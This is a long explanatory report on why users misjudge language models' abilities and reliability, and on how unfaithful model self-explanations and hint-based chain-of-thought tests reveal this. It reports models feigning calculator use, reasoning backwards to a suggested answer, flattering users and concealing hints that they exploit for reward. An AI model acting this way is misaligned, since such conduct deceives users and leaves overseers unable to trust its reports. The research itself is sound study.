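In the 99% column (*α* = 99), nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that the estimated user gave the model a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right. The figure is much the same for Alpaca, so people's misplaced confidence was considerable for every model and barely greater for the strongest. However, the score doesn't apply a 99% threshold. A person who insisted on 99% would not hand over a question she thought the model had a 60% chance of getting right, so the column measures misplaced confidence and not the harm that would follow from it.

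BERT predicted these beliefs, and none came from people who had used the models in question. Each prediction was based on a single observed answer, whereas a regular user sees hundreds. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that individuals may generalise differently from the average and that how people generalise may change as they learn more about language models. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and there seems to be no published replication with models from 2025 or 2026.

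*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a newer experiment that also used GPT-4, but asked 28 participants to predict the model's answers to follow-up questions, not whether it would be right. Before they saw any explanation from the model, their predictions were right 61% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 36% on questions that reversed an assumption in the original to 82% on questions that adjusted a quantity or degree. An average over several kinds of question can hide one that people usually get wrong.

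### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Someone who can solve a hard problem can usually solve an easy one of the same type, and teachers rely on this when they grade exams. Solving a hard problem or failing an easy one is stronger evidence about a pupil's ability than solving an easy problem or failing a hard one. Suppose that a strong pupil solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 70% and 15%. The strong pupil is four times as likely as the weak one to solve a hard problem, but only about 1.4 times as likely to solve an easy one. The weak pupil is six times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem, but only about twice as likely to fail a hard one.

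Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people apply this reasoning to AI without asking whether the same problems are hard for it. They call this human projection. In their model, a person's idea of how difficult a task is for the AI is a weighted average,

*λδ*ᴴ + (1 − *λ*)*δ*ᴬ,

where *δ*ᴴ is the difficulty for humans, *δ*ᴬ is the true difficulty for the AI, and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. At *λ* = 0, the person judges the AI's difficulties correctly. At *λ* = 1, she assumes they are the same as a human's.

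Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured human difficulty as the share of adult test-takers who got a problem wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems, while the average person solved 67%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including those nearly everyone could solve.

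In the main experiment, 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's success on these problems and another 222 predicted the success of a randomly chosen person. Both groups expected less success on problems that are harder for humans, but the slope was about half as steep for ChatGPT (−0.32 against −0.65). After seeing one result, participants lost more confidence in ChatGPT if it had failed an easy problem rather than a hard one, and gained more if it had solved a hard problem rather than an easy one. Human difficulty barely predicted ChatGPT's success on this test, so none of these adjustments was justified.

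*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), a larger study of the systems themselves, gives a more favourable view of people's judgement. It tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, questions about the size and location of cities, science questions, and rearranging or extracting information from text. The researchers rated each item by the percentage of ordinary people they expected to fail it. For addition, the rating depended on the number of carries, and for anagrams on the number of letters. They gave the models each task in 15 natural phrasings.

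Zhou and colleagues found that models were generally less accurate on problems that people find harder. Dreyfuss and Raux found otherwise for ChatGPT, probably in part because they used different problems. Dreyfuss and Raux used only ordinary school mathematics, while Zhou and colleagues included sums with up to 100 digits and anagrams of up to 20 letters. Over a range that wide, how hard people find a problem is a useful guide to how well a model will do on average.

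Models can fail even on easy items. Zhou and colleagues looked for a level of difficulty below which a model made no errors, so that a user could safely stop checking, and found almost none. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty. The one exception was easy science questions, on which GPT-4 was nearly perfect.

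Zhou and colleagues explain why generalising from a few answers can make a better model riskier to use. Early models failed at sums such as 20 + 183, so nobody used them for addition. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, and people might reasonably use them as calculators. Such a model may still fail to add 3,913 and 92, and the user doesn't check the answer because the model got the longer sums right.

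Outside researchers praised the study but doubted how far it applies. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia pointed out that anagrams, sums and geography are particularly difficult for language models and that few people use the models for these tasks. Josep Curto, from the same university, noted that the human participants were not experts. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid objected that the models were from 2023. He had tried the paper's example questions on o1-preview, a later OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, and found that it did markedly better where GPT-4 had failed.

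Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published a separate document with dozens of failures from newer models, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They call the examples anecdotal. Such examples can show that a problem still exists but not how common it is. Haya Coll's informal test, which points the other way, can't show how common it is either. Even a large improvement would not remove the mismatch, because a user can go a long time without seeing a rare failure.

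### The jagged frontier

Tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of the boundary of what AI can do, so a user cannot rely on keeping the harder tasks for herself. This boundary is often called a "jagged frontier", a phrase from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), which reports a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. As Dreyfuss and Raux summarise it, giving highly trained consultants access to GPT-4 led to a net loss of productivity when they misjudged whether a task lay beyond its competence; evidently, they could not locate the boundary from their professional skill.

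Dreyfuss and Raux reproduced this situation in the laboratory, with a boundary they controlled. Participants saw "blue" problems, of which humans solved 78%, and "green" problems, of which humans solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of each. For each of 60 problems, participants chose whether a human or the AI should attempt it, and then learned whether their choice had succeeded. They then assigned ten more problems of each colour. The best decision was to give the blue problems to humans and the green ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to humans.

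The theory of human projection predicts that people will have trouble settling on the best decision about which problems to give an AI. A person who sees the AI beat humans on hard problems concludes that it has more ability. Because she treats ability as a single quantity, she expects the AI to beat humans on easy problems too, so she also gives it those. In this model, using AI for only the hard problems or only the easy ones is never a stable outcome, even if it would give the best results.

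The results partly support this. In one condition, the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, and 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem. In the other, the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", and 15% did so. The share who chose the best division was 55% in the first condition and 73% in the second. Most people in both conditions therefore found the boundary, contrary to the theory. However, they had coloured labels that sorted the problems correctly and immediate feedback on every choice, both of which are rare at work. The groups were also small, with 59 and 58 people.

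The belief that AI has one general level of ability also appears in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023). Participants in the experiment expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. They tended to overestimate its performance relative to their own.

Projection can also make people too pessimistic. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Dewey occasionally misunderstands a question and answers a different one. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where in the car to install the seat or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer is useful, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

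One experiment used pairs of real conversations in which the chatbot Dewey had failed at the same question, once in an understandable way and once in a strange way. Parents had rated both answers equally useless. About half of the 905 current or expecting parents in the experiment saw the understandable errors, and the rest saw the strange ones. The strange errors reduced trust by 75% more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen strange errors chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable errors.

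Both sets of errors came from the same chatbot, and parents rated a large majority of its answers as highly useful, so the difference in trust could not reflect a difference in quality. Still, someone who knows nothing else about a chatbot might reasonably take a bizarre error as a bad sign. The effect on later use is less certain, because only 1.3% and 3.3% of the two groups, about six and fifteen people, went on to use Dewey.

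A parent who stops using a chatbot after one strange answer will never see the good answers that might have changed her mind. But someone who trusts the chatbot too much will keep using it, and each use is another chance to notice an error.

### Defining a concept and using it

People also tend to assume that anyone who can explain a concept can use it. A student who correctly explains the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it, can normally recognise an example. An examiner therefore needs only a few well-chosen questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these "keystone" questions and argues that a language model can answer them correctly without having grasped the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine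 the Great.

The argument also applies to benchmarks, many of which consist of questions written to test people. If a model can answer the questions without being able to apply the concept, its score is weak evidence of how it will perform in use.

Vafa and colleagues had already found such a case. Llama-2 (70B) correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality is based on. Respondents who saw this answer became more confident that the model could tell which of two short stories described something clearly wrong, but it answered that question incorrectly. In one story, the narrator stabs someone, and in the other, a parent takes away a son's games because he skipped school.

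People also recite definitions they can't apply, which weakens the contrast between models and humans and leaves room for doubt about whether "understanding" is the right word for what the model lacks. Whatever the right word is, a user can still be wrong about what the model can do. Suppose she asks an assistant to explain the sunk-cost fallacy and then trusts it to find examples in a board's minutes. Her expectation is wrong if the assistant can explain the fallacy but can't find the examples. She can check by giving it minutes in which she already knows where the examples are.

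### Predicting a chatbot's character

People generalise about character as well as skill. Many services let users create their own chatbot by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions given to the model before the conversation starts. Someone who writes a prompt such as "be warm and supportive" expects it to produce a certain character. But the instruction might also make the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flatters people and agrees with them too readily.

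Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people in the United States to write a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot. Before talking to it, participants rated the character they expected on eight scales from 0 to 10, such as sycophantic to honest. The two ends of each scale gave 16 traits, but toxicity never appeared in the measurements, which left 15.

The researchers compared these predictions with activity inside the model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To find the pattern for empathy, for instance, they had the model respond to the same situations under instructions to be empathetic and under instructions to be cold. The difference between its average internal activity in the two cases gave a direction, **b**. For each participant's prompt they took the activity **a** at the prompt's last word or word fragment and calculated

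*s* = **a** · **b** / ‖**b**‖,

which measures how far the activity points in the empathetic direction. They then rescaled the result using the highest and lowest scores they could obtain from prompts written for that purpose.

Participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, truthful and honest than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues call this a pronounced optimism bias. It holds for most of the desirable traits, but participants slightly underestimated how respectful their chatbots would be. Sycophancy was the only undesirable trait they underestimated. They slightly overestimated how antisocial the chatbots would be and were about right on three other undesirable traits. The largest error was on seriousness, a neutral trait, which they greatly underestimated.

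The study never compared the predictions with what the chatbots said, so these results don't show that the chatbots behaved differently from what their creators expected. The scores are also only an estimate of behaviour, and a better one for some traits than for others. When the researchers generated test prompts with a trait at five strengths, the requested strength explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for traits such as empathy and formality. It explained a little over half for sycophancy and only 34% for a tendency to make things up.

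Another problem is that a participant who gives honesty 8 out of 10 may not mean 80% of the highest score that any prompt could produce. If she doesn't, part of her "overestimate" comes from converting her rating to that scale. Karny and colleagues say that their coarse rating scale may also have made predictions look more extreme than they were. Correlations don't depend on the units, and on all 15 traits, people who predicted more of a trait tended to get more of it (for empathy, the correlation was 0.68). The study therefore gives better evidence that people can tell which prompts will produce more of a trait than that they misjudge how much.

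After making their predictions, participants talked to their chatbots for up to ten minutes and could change the prompt. About half had seen a chart of the scores, but they revised their prompts no more often than the rest. Both groups were satisfied that they had arrived at the character they wanted, with average ratings of about 6 out of 7. A short conversation may be a poor test of the trait they had underestimated, because someone looking for emotional support may think a chatbot that agrees with everything she says is working well.

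## How fluent, long and confident answers raise trust without raising accuracy

A user who can't check whether an answer is right may judge it by how well it is written. This is sensible with people, because those who write clearly and confidently about a subject often know it well. But language models can write that way about almost anything, whether or not the facts are right.

### Why fluency is a good cue in people

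Processing fluency is how easy a piece of information feels to take in. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often.

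The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations. Repetition has a stronger effect, 0.49 in a meta-analysis of 70 studies. Rhyme also makes claims more believable. People are more likely to believe that birds of a feather "flock together" than that they "flock conjointly". In a 2009 review, the psychologists Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer argued that fluency affects judgements in much the same way whatever its source. Schwarz (2020) lists truth, trust and risk among those judgements.

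Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, ask when people are justified in relying on fluency to judge truth. People process statements more easily if they have met them before, so fluency is a reliable cue as long as most of the statements they meet are true. People also seem to learn the link between fluency and truth from experience. In an experiment by Unkelbach, one group practised on statements whose truth or falsity was known, and all the easy-to-read ones were false. Afterwards, this group was more likely to believe new statements that were hard to read.

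Fluency can also be a sign of competence, since people who know a subject can usually explain it smoothly, while people who don't tend to hesitate or stay vague. How much a fluent answer should raise a listener's confidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is the share of right answers that are fluent divided by the share of wrong answers that are fluent.

Suppose a colleague is right 70% of the time, and is fluent in 80% of her right answers but only 30% of her wrong ones. A fluent answer from her then has an 86% chance of being right. If a language model is also right 70% of the time but is fluent in 99% of its answers, right or wrong, a fluent answer from it has only a 70% chance of being right.

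A model can be this fluent because it needs far less text to learn style than to learn facts. Every legal document in its training data shows how to format a citation, but only a few may mention a particular case, so the model can produce a perfectly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist. Unkelbach's experiment suggests that users could learn to stop treating fluency as a sign of truth, but his participants knew which practice statements were false.

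### What models' probabilities reveal and readers miss

Language models have some information about which of their answers are likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that information reaches the reader. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions about academic and professional subjects, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on trivia questions, which it answered in a few words.

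For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probability that the model gave to its chosen option as its internal confidence. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". They then had the model write an explanation of each answer. Across the two main experiments, 301 people in the United States each rated 40 answers, estimating the probability that each was right. They saw the explanations but not the internal confidence.

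Steyvers and colleagues compared readers with models in two ways. For calibration, they sorted the answers into groups *B*ₘ by stated or internal confidence and calculated

ECE = Σ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) · |conf(*B*ₘ) − acc(*B*ₘ)|,

where *N* is the number of answers, conf is the average confidence in a group and acc is the share of its answers that were right. For discrimination, they used the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The two can come apart. A reader who gives 60% to every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but she can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

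In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 for both GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini. The readers' confidence had an AUC between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that readers' confidence was further from the actual rate of right answers than the models' confidence was. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

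The choice of questions probably made the calibration gap larger than it would be in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right, PaLM 2 50% and GPT-4o mini 63%. A reader who expected GPT-3.5 to be right 70% of the time would have been 15 points too confident on these questions, even if 70% was a fair estimate for the questions people usually ask. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because the AUC doesn't depend on how confident a reader is overall.

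Most participants also lacked expert knowledge of the subjects, so they had to judge mostly by the writing. A specialist might have noticed mistakes in the content. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% did no better than the rest, but self-ratings are a weak measure of expertise.

### Convincing explanations of false claims

An explanation can do harm even if explanations help on average. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and half were true. One group had no help, a second saw ten Wikipedia passages, and a third read an explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which had been given the same passages. A fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, and a fifth saw both the passages and the explanation.

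People with no help were right 59% of the time. Explanations raised this to 74% and the passages to 73%, but people with explanations needed only about a minute per claim, compared with two and a half minutes for the passages. These averages hide a large difference between right and wrong explanations:

| What people saw | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
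| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

*Share of claims that people judged correctly.*

ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so its explanations helped more often than they hurt. But when it was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people with no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed anything odd. Many said the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Showing arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance, but people did no better overall than with the passages alone.

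The model is old and each group had only 16 people, but a newer experiment also suggests that people have trouble telling good advice from bad by reading it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. They used the fifth conversation to measure how persuasive the assistant had become.

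When participants weren't told the correct answers, the assistant with a record of being wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one with a record of being right 38%. Jones and colleagues concluded that the two were equally persuasive. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. A full conversation was also far more persuasive than a hint that only named the answer, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Unlike ordinary assistants, these had instructions to argue for a particular answer, and the researchers had chosen questions that people find difficult. The results therefore show how little people could learn from the conversations alone, but they don't measure how often ordinary assistants mislead people.

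### Length and detail

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", in about nine words. Across the three models, people were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. Yet they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (AUC 0.54) than with the nine-word version (AUC 0.57).

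People have some reason to prefer an answer with an argument, since an argument gives them something to check. These readers mostly couldn't check it, so the extra text made them more confident but no more discerning. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found a similar preference when they asked people which of two answers they trusted more. Many chose the objectively worse answer if it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on.

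Small differences in length may not matter. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither the length nor the readability of an assistant's answers predicted how much it changed people's minds. The experiment was a weak test of length, because the answers differed by only about 21 words between conditions and length changed together with other features. The result is still a reason to be cautious about applying the fluency research to chatbots. Most chatbot answers are already easy to read, so making them slightly easier may add little trust.

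### Whether readers pay attention to hedges

Better wording could help readers, because they pay attention to expressions of doubt. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure", and "I am sure" raised their confidence further. This held for all three models and both types of question. *U-Lens* (2026) cites several other studies in which uncertain wording affected people's trust, reliance and decisions.

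Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Different people had seen the same question with different wordings, so the researchers kept only the ratings where wording and confidence matched. For answers with low internal confidence, for example, they kept the ratings from people who had seen the "not sure" version. Both gaps narrowed for all three models. This was a simulation, and no participant saw a consistent series of matched answers. People who saw such a series might learn that the wording was reliable and trust it more.

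Matched wording didn't make participants' own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't tell them which other option was correct. In everyday use, though, people can look up an answer they doubt, so a good warning may be more useful than this result suggests.

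The wording can also reflect only the information the model has. The charity analyst's assistant received just the first ten pages of a report, so it might be very confident in a summary that missed the retraction on page 40, and a hedge based on its internal confidence would not have warned her.

Hedges also affect reliance differently in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 people bilingual in English and French, 45 in English and German, and 45 in English and Japanese. Each participant saw 60 difficult geography questions, 30 in each of their languages, with only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. When the opening was emphatic, participants relied on the AI 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese.

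Japanese speakers routinely hedge more than English speakers, and GPT-4o followed this norm, with hedges making up 59% of its expressions of confidence in Japanese. But participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. This is reasonable with people, because a hedge is weak evidence of doubt if speakers use it even when they are sure. So a model that hedges more often won't necessarily make its users more careful.

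Rathi and colleagues also used translated multiple-choice questions to measure how often emphatic answers were wrong. GPT-4o's were wrong 11% of the time in English, 15% in Japanese and 18% in Mandarin. They multiplied these error rates by how often people relied on emphatic answers, and estimated that people would rely on a wrong one 7.5% of the time in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The error rates and reliance rates come from different sets of questions, so these estimates are better for comparing languages than for predicting how often real users rely on wrong answers.

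GPT-4o's emphatic answers were somewhat more likely to be right. In English, 89% of them were correct, compared with 81% of its answers overall. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was right about 23% of the time in German whether it was emphatic or not, which is no better than guessing among four options.

Very confident wording isn't always the most persuasive. In an experiment with 304 people, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that detailed answers and a moderately confident tone moved people towards the AI's position. Definitive statements could make them less willing to change sides, and a low-confidence tone could push them away from the AI's suggestion.

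Other ways of showing doubt can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often, without helping them detect errors. A single mark for the whole answer reduced people's confidence in their own final answers. Marks on the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead.

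### How well current models express doubt

Participants in these experiments saw hedges because researchers had asked the models for them. According to earlier work that Rathi and colleagues cite, models rarely mention their confidence unless prompted. Participants relied on plain answers, such as "The answer is...", even more than on emphatic ones, so they relied most on the kind of answer chatbots usually give.

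When researchers ask models to state their confidence as a number, the results depend heavily on the model. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had models match short texts to writers of different ages and state how confident they were.

| Model | Right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
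| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |

*Accuracy and stated confidence of four of the six models.*

*Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested newer models on the harder task of naming a text's author. The Claude models again stated less confidence than their accuracy warranted. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% but was right 5% of the time. It named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 5.1% of its answers, compared with 0.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was moderately overconfident, stating an average confidence of 22% and being right 15% of the time.

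Both tasks are unusual, and a model's calibration can change with the form of the question. In Chhikara (2025), *Mind the Confidence Gap*, GPT-4o answered 35% of a set of difficult factual questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.45. When it could choose between the correct answer and three wrong ones, it got 73% right and its calibration error fell to 0.04. A user who saw only the multiple-choice results would have good reason to trust the model's stated confidence, but would be badly wrong to trust it on questions without answer choices.

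Most users see a model's confidence expressed in words rather than percentages. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether a model consistently uses each hedge to mean the same thing. If a model always used "perhaps" when it was nearly certain, a regular user could learn to allow for that. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions and told the models to hedge when uncertain.

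To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence *s*, Liu and Cohan had it answer the same question *K* more times and calculated

conf(*s*) = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict *s*) / *K*.

Liu and Cohan estimated the confidence that a phrase such as "I think" stood for by averaging the model's confidence over all the sentences containing it. For GPT-5, the average from one part of a question set differed by 0.11 from the model's confidence in new sentences of the same kind. When they applied the average to a different question set, the difference was 0.26. A user who learned what GPT-5's "probably" meant for trivia could therefore badly misjudge the model's confidence when it used the word about something else.

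Most models ranked their phrases in roughly the same order from task to task. Much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences. Another limitation is that the measure counts a model as fully confident if it gives the same wrong answer every time.

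*MRI-Eval* (2026) tested whether hedging predicted errors in 5,460 free-text answers from four models to questions about the physics and operation of MRI scanners. Hedging predicted errors no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.50, so a technician could not have used words like "probably" to decide which answers to check. The result covers only one specialised field.

### Why models hedge so little

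A common explanation for why language models sound more certain than they should is that people trained them to. Developers typically have human raters compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answers the raters prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that this preference data can contain errors because longer answers can look more helpful than they are and raters sometimes prefer a fluent wrong answer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so models learn to sound as if they know.

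Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose a confident answer over an equally accurate hedged one 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard formulation, training maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight *β*, for departing from the original model. If training reached the optimum, it would multiply the original odds of a confident answer by

1.5^(1/*β*).

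With *β* = 0.1, this is about 58, so a model that had been confident in half of its answers would become confident in 98% of them. With *β* = 0.5, it would become confident in 69%. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, and developers can correct for biases they know about, so the calculation shows only how such a bias could grow.

There is limited direct evidence that preference training is the main cause of overconfidence. *The Polite Liar* makes an argument but reports no experiment. Steyvers and colleagues present preference training as a hypothesis. Chhikara notes that earlier work found it can amplify overconfidence, but that how much and under what conditions remain largely unexplored. Overconfidence also isn't inevitable, since the Claude models were underconfident in the two authorship tasks, at least when asked for a number.

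Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible cause. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and each depends on the text so far. Once the model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be an argument for it, however uncertain the choice was. Their procedure would have encouraged this, because it fixed the answer before asking for an explanation. Whether such an explanation gives the real reasons for the answer is a separate problem.

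A reward model could favour hedges in the right places if raters knew which answers were wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fact-checking and expert raters for this purpose. Without them, a rater comparing two answers on an unfamiliar topic has little more information than the readers in the Steyvers experiments, and her choices can train the language model to produce the kind of writing that misled those readers.

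## What a system's own explanations lead users to believe

A user who asks an AI system how it reached an answer will usually get a clear account. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of programmers whose only check on generated code was to ask the model to explain it. But a language model writes an explanation the same way it writes everything else, by continuing the text so far, and it learned what explanations look like from text that people wrote. Its explanation may therefore not describe the process that produced the answer.

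An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the output. An explanation can be correct without being faithful, since a model can guess a right answer and then write a correct argument for it. A reader can use that argument to check the answer, but she would be wrong to conclude that the model will work out other answers the same way.

The charity analyst's assistant receives only the first ten pages of the report. If she asked how it had prepared a summary, it might describe reading the report from beginning to end, which would make her more confident in her false belief that it had read the whole thing.

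### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, adds two-digit numbers. They broke its internal activity into "features", patterns that each respond to something recognisable in the text, and worked out which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for sums near 92. The other path handles only the last digit. Its central feature works like an entry in an addition table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten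 apart, so 95 is the closest one to any estimate between 90 and 100.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The model did add the last digits, but the researchers found no carrying and no separate sum of the tens. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, while its own method of adding emerged because it produced the right numbers.

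The addition-table feature was also active in text where nobody had asked for a sum. It helped the model predict 1995 as the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count up from 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature determines the last digit.

Other models also seem to have their own methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that winds around as it advances. They propose that the models add by combining rotations, as on a clock face. On a circle with ten positions, for example, 36 is six-tenths of a turn from zero and 59 is nine-tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5.

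For two-digit sums, the school method of carrying digits gives the same results as the method traced in the model, which combines the last digit with a rough estimate. A user who believes the model's explanation that it carries will therefore predict its answers correctly, but only by accident. The two methods could give different results on longer sums, because carrying works on numbers of any length, whereas a last digit and a rough estimate don't determine the middle digits. The tracing involved no users, so it is unknown whether people who read such an explanation trust a model too much on long sums.

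The same model sometimes explains itself faithfully. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched an internal calculation of the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator and was apparently guessing. In another version, the researchers added to the prompt that the user had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the written reasoning changed to reach it. Someone reading the steps would have had little reason to trust the square root more than the cosine.

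### Tests with planted hints

Tracing a model's internal activity is laborious, so most evidence about faithfulness comes from a simpler test. Researchers give a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. The score is

(switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switched answers).

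Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they biased the prompts, for instance by placing the right answers in the worked examples in a pattern, or by attributing a suggested answer to an authority. The bias changed the models' answers, but it did not appear in their written reasoning.

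Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write much longer chains of thought. Young reports that Chen and colleagues gave two of these models multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length did not indicate a more complete explanation. When training led a model to exploit hints more often to earn rewards, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

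Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29% of the hinted runs. How often the models mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Overall, the models mentioned 54% of hints that invite sycophancy and 36% of hints that appeal to consistency.

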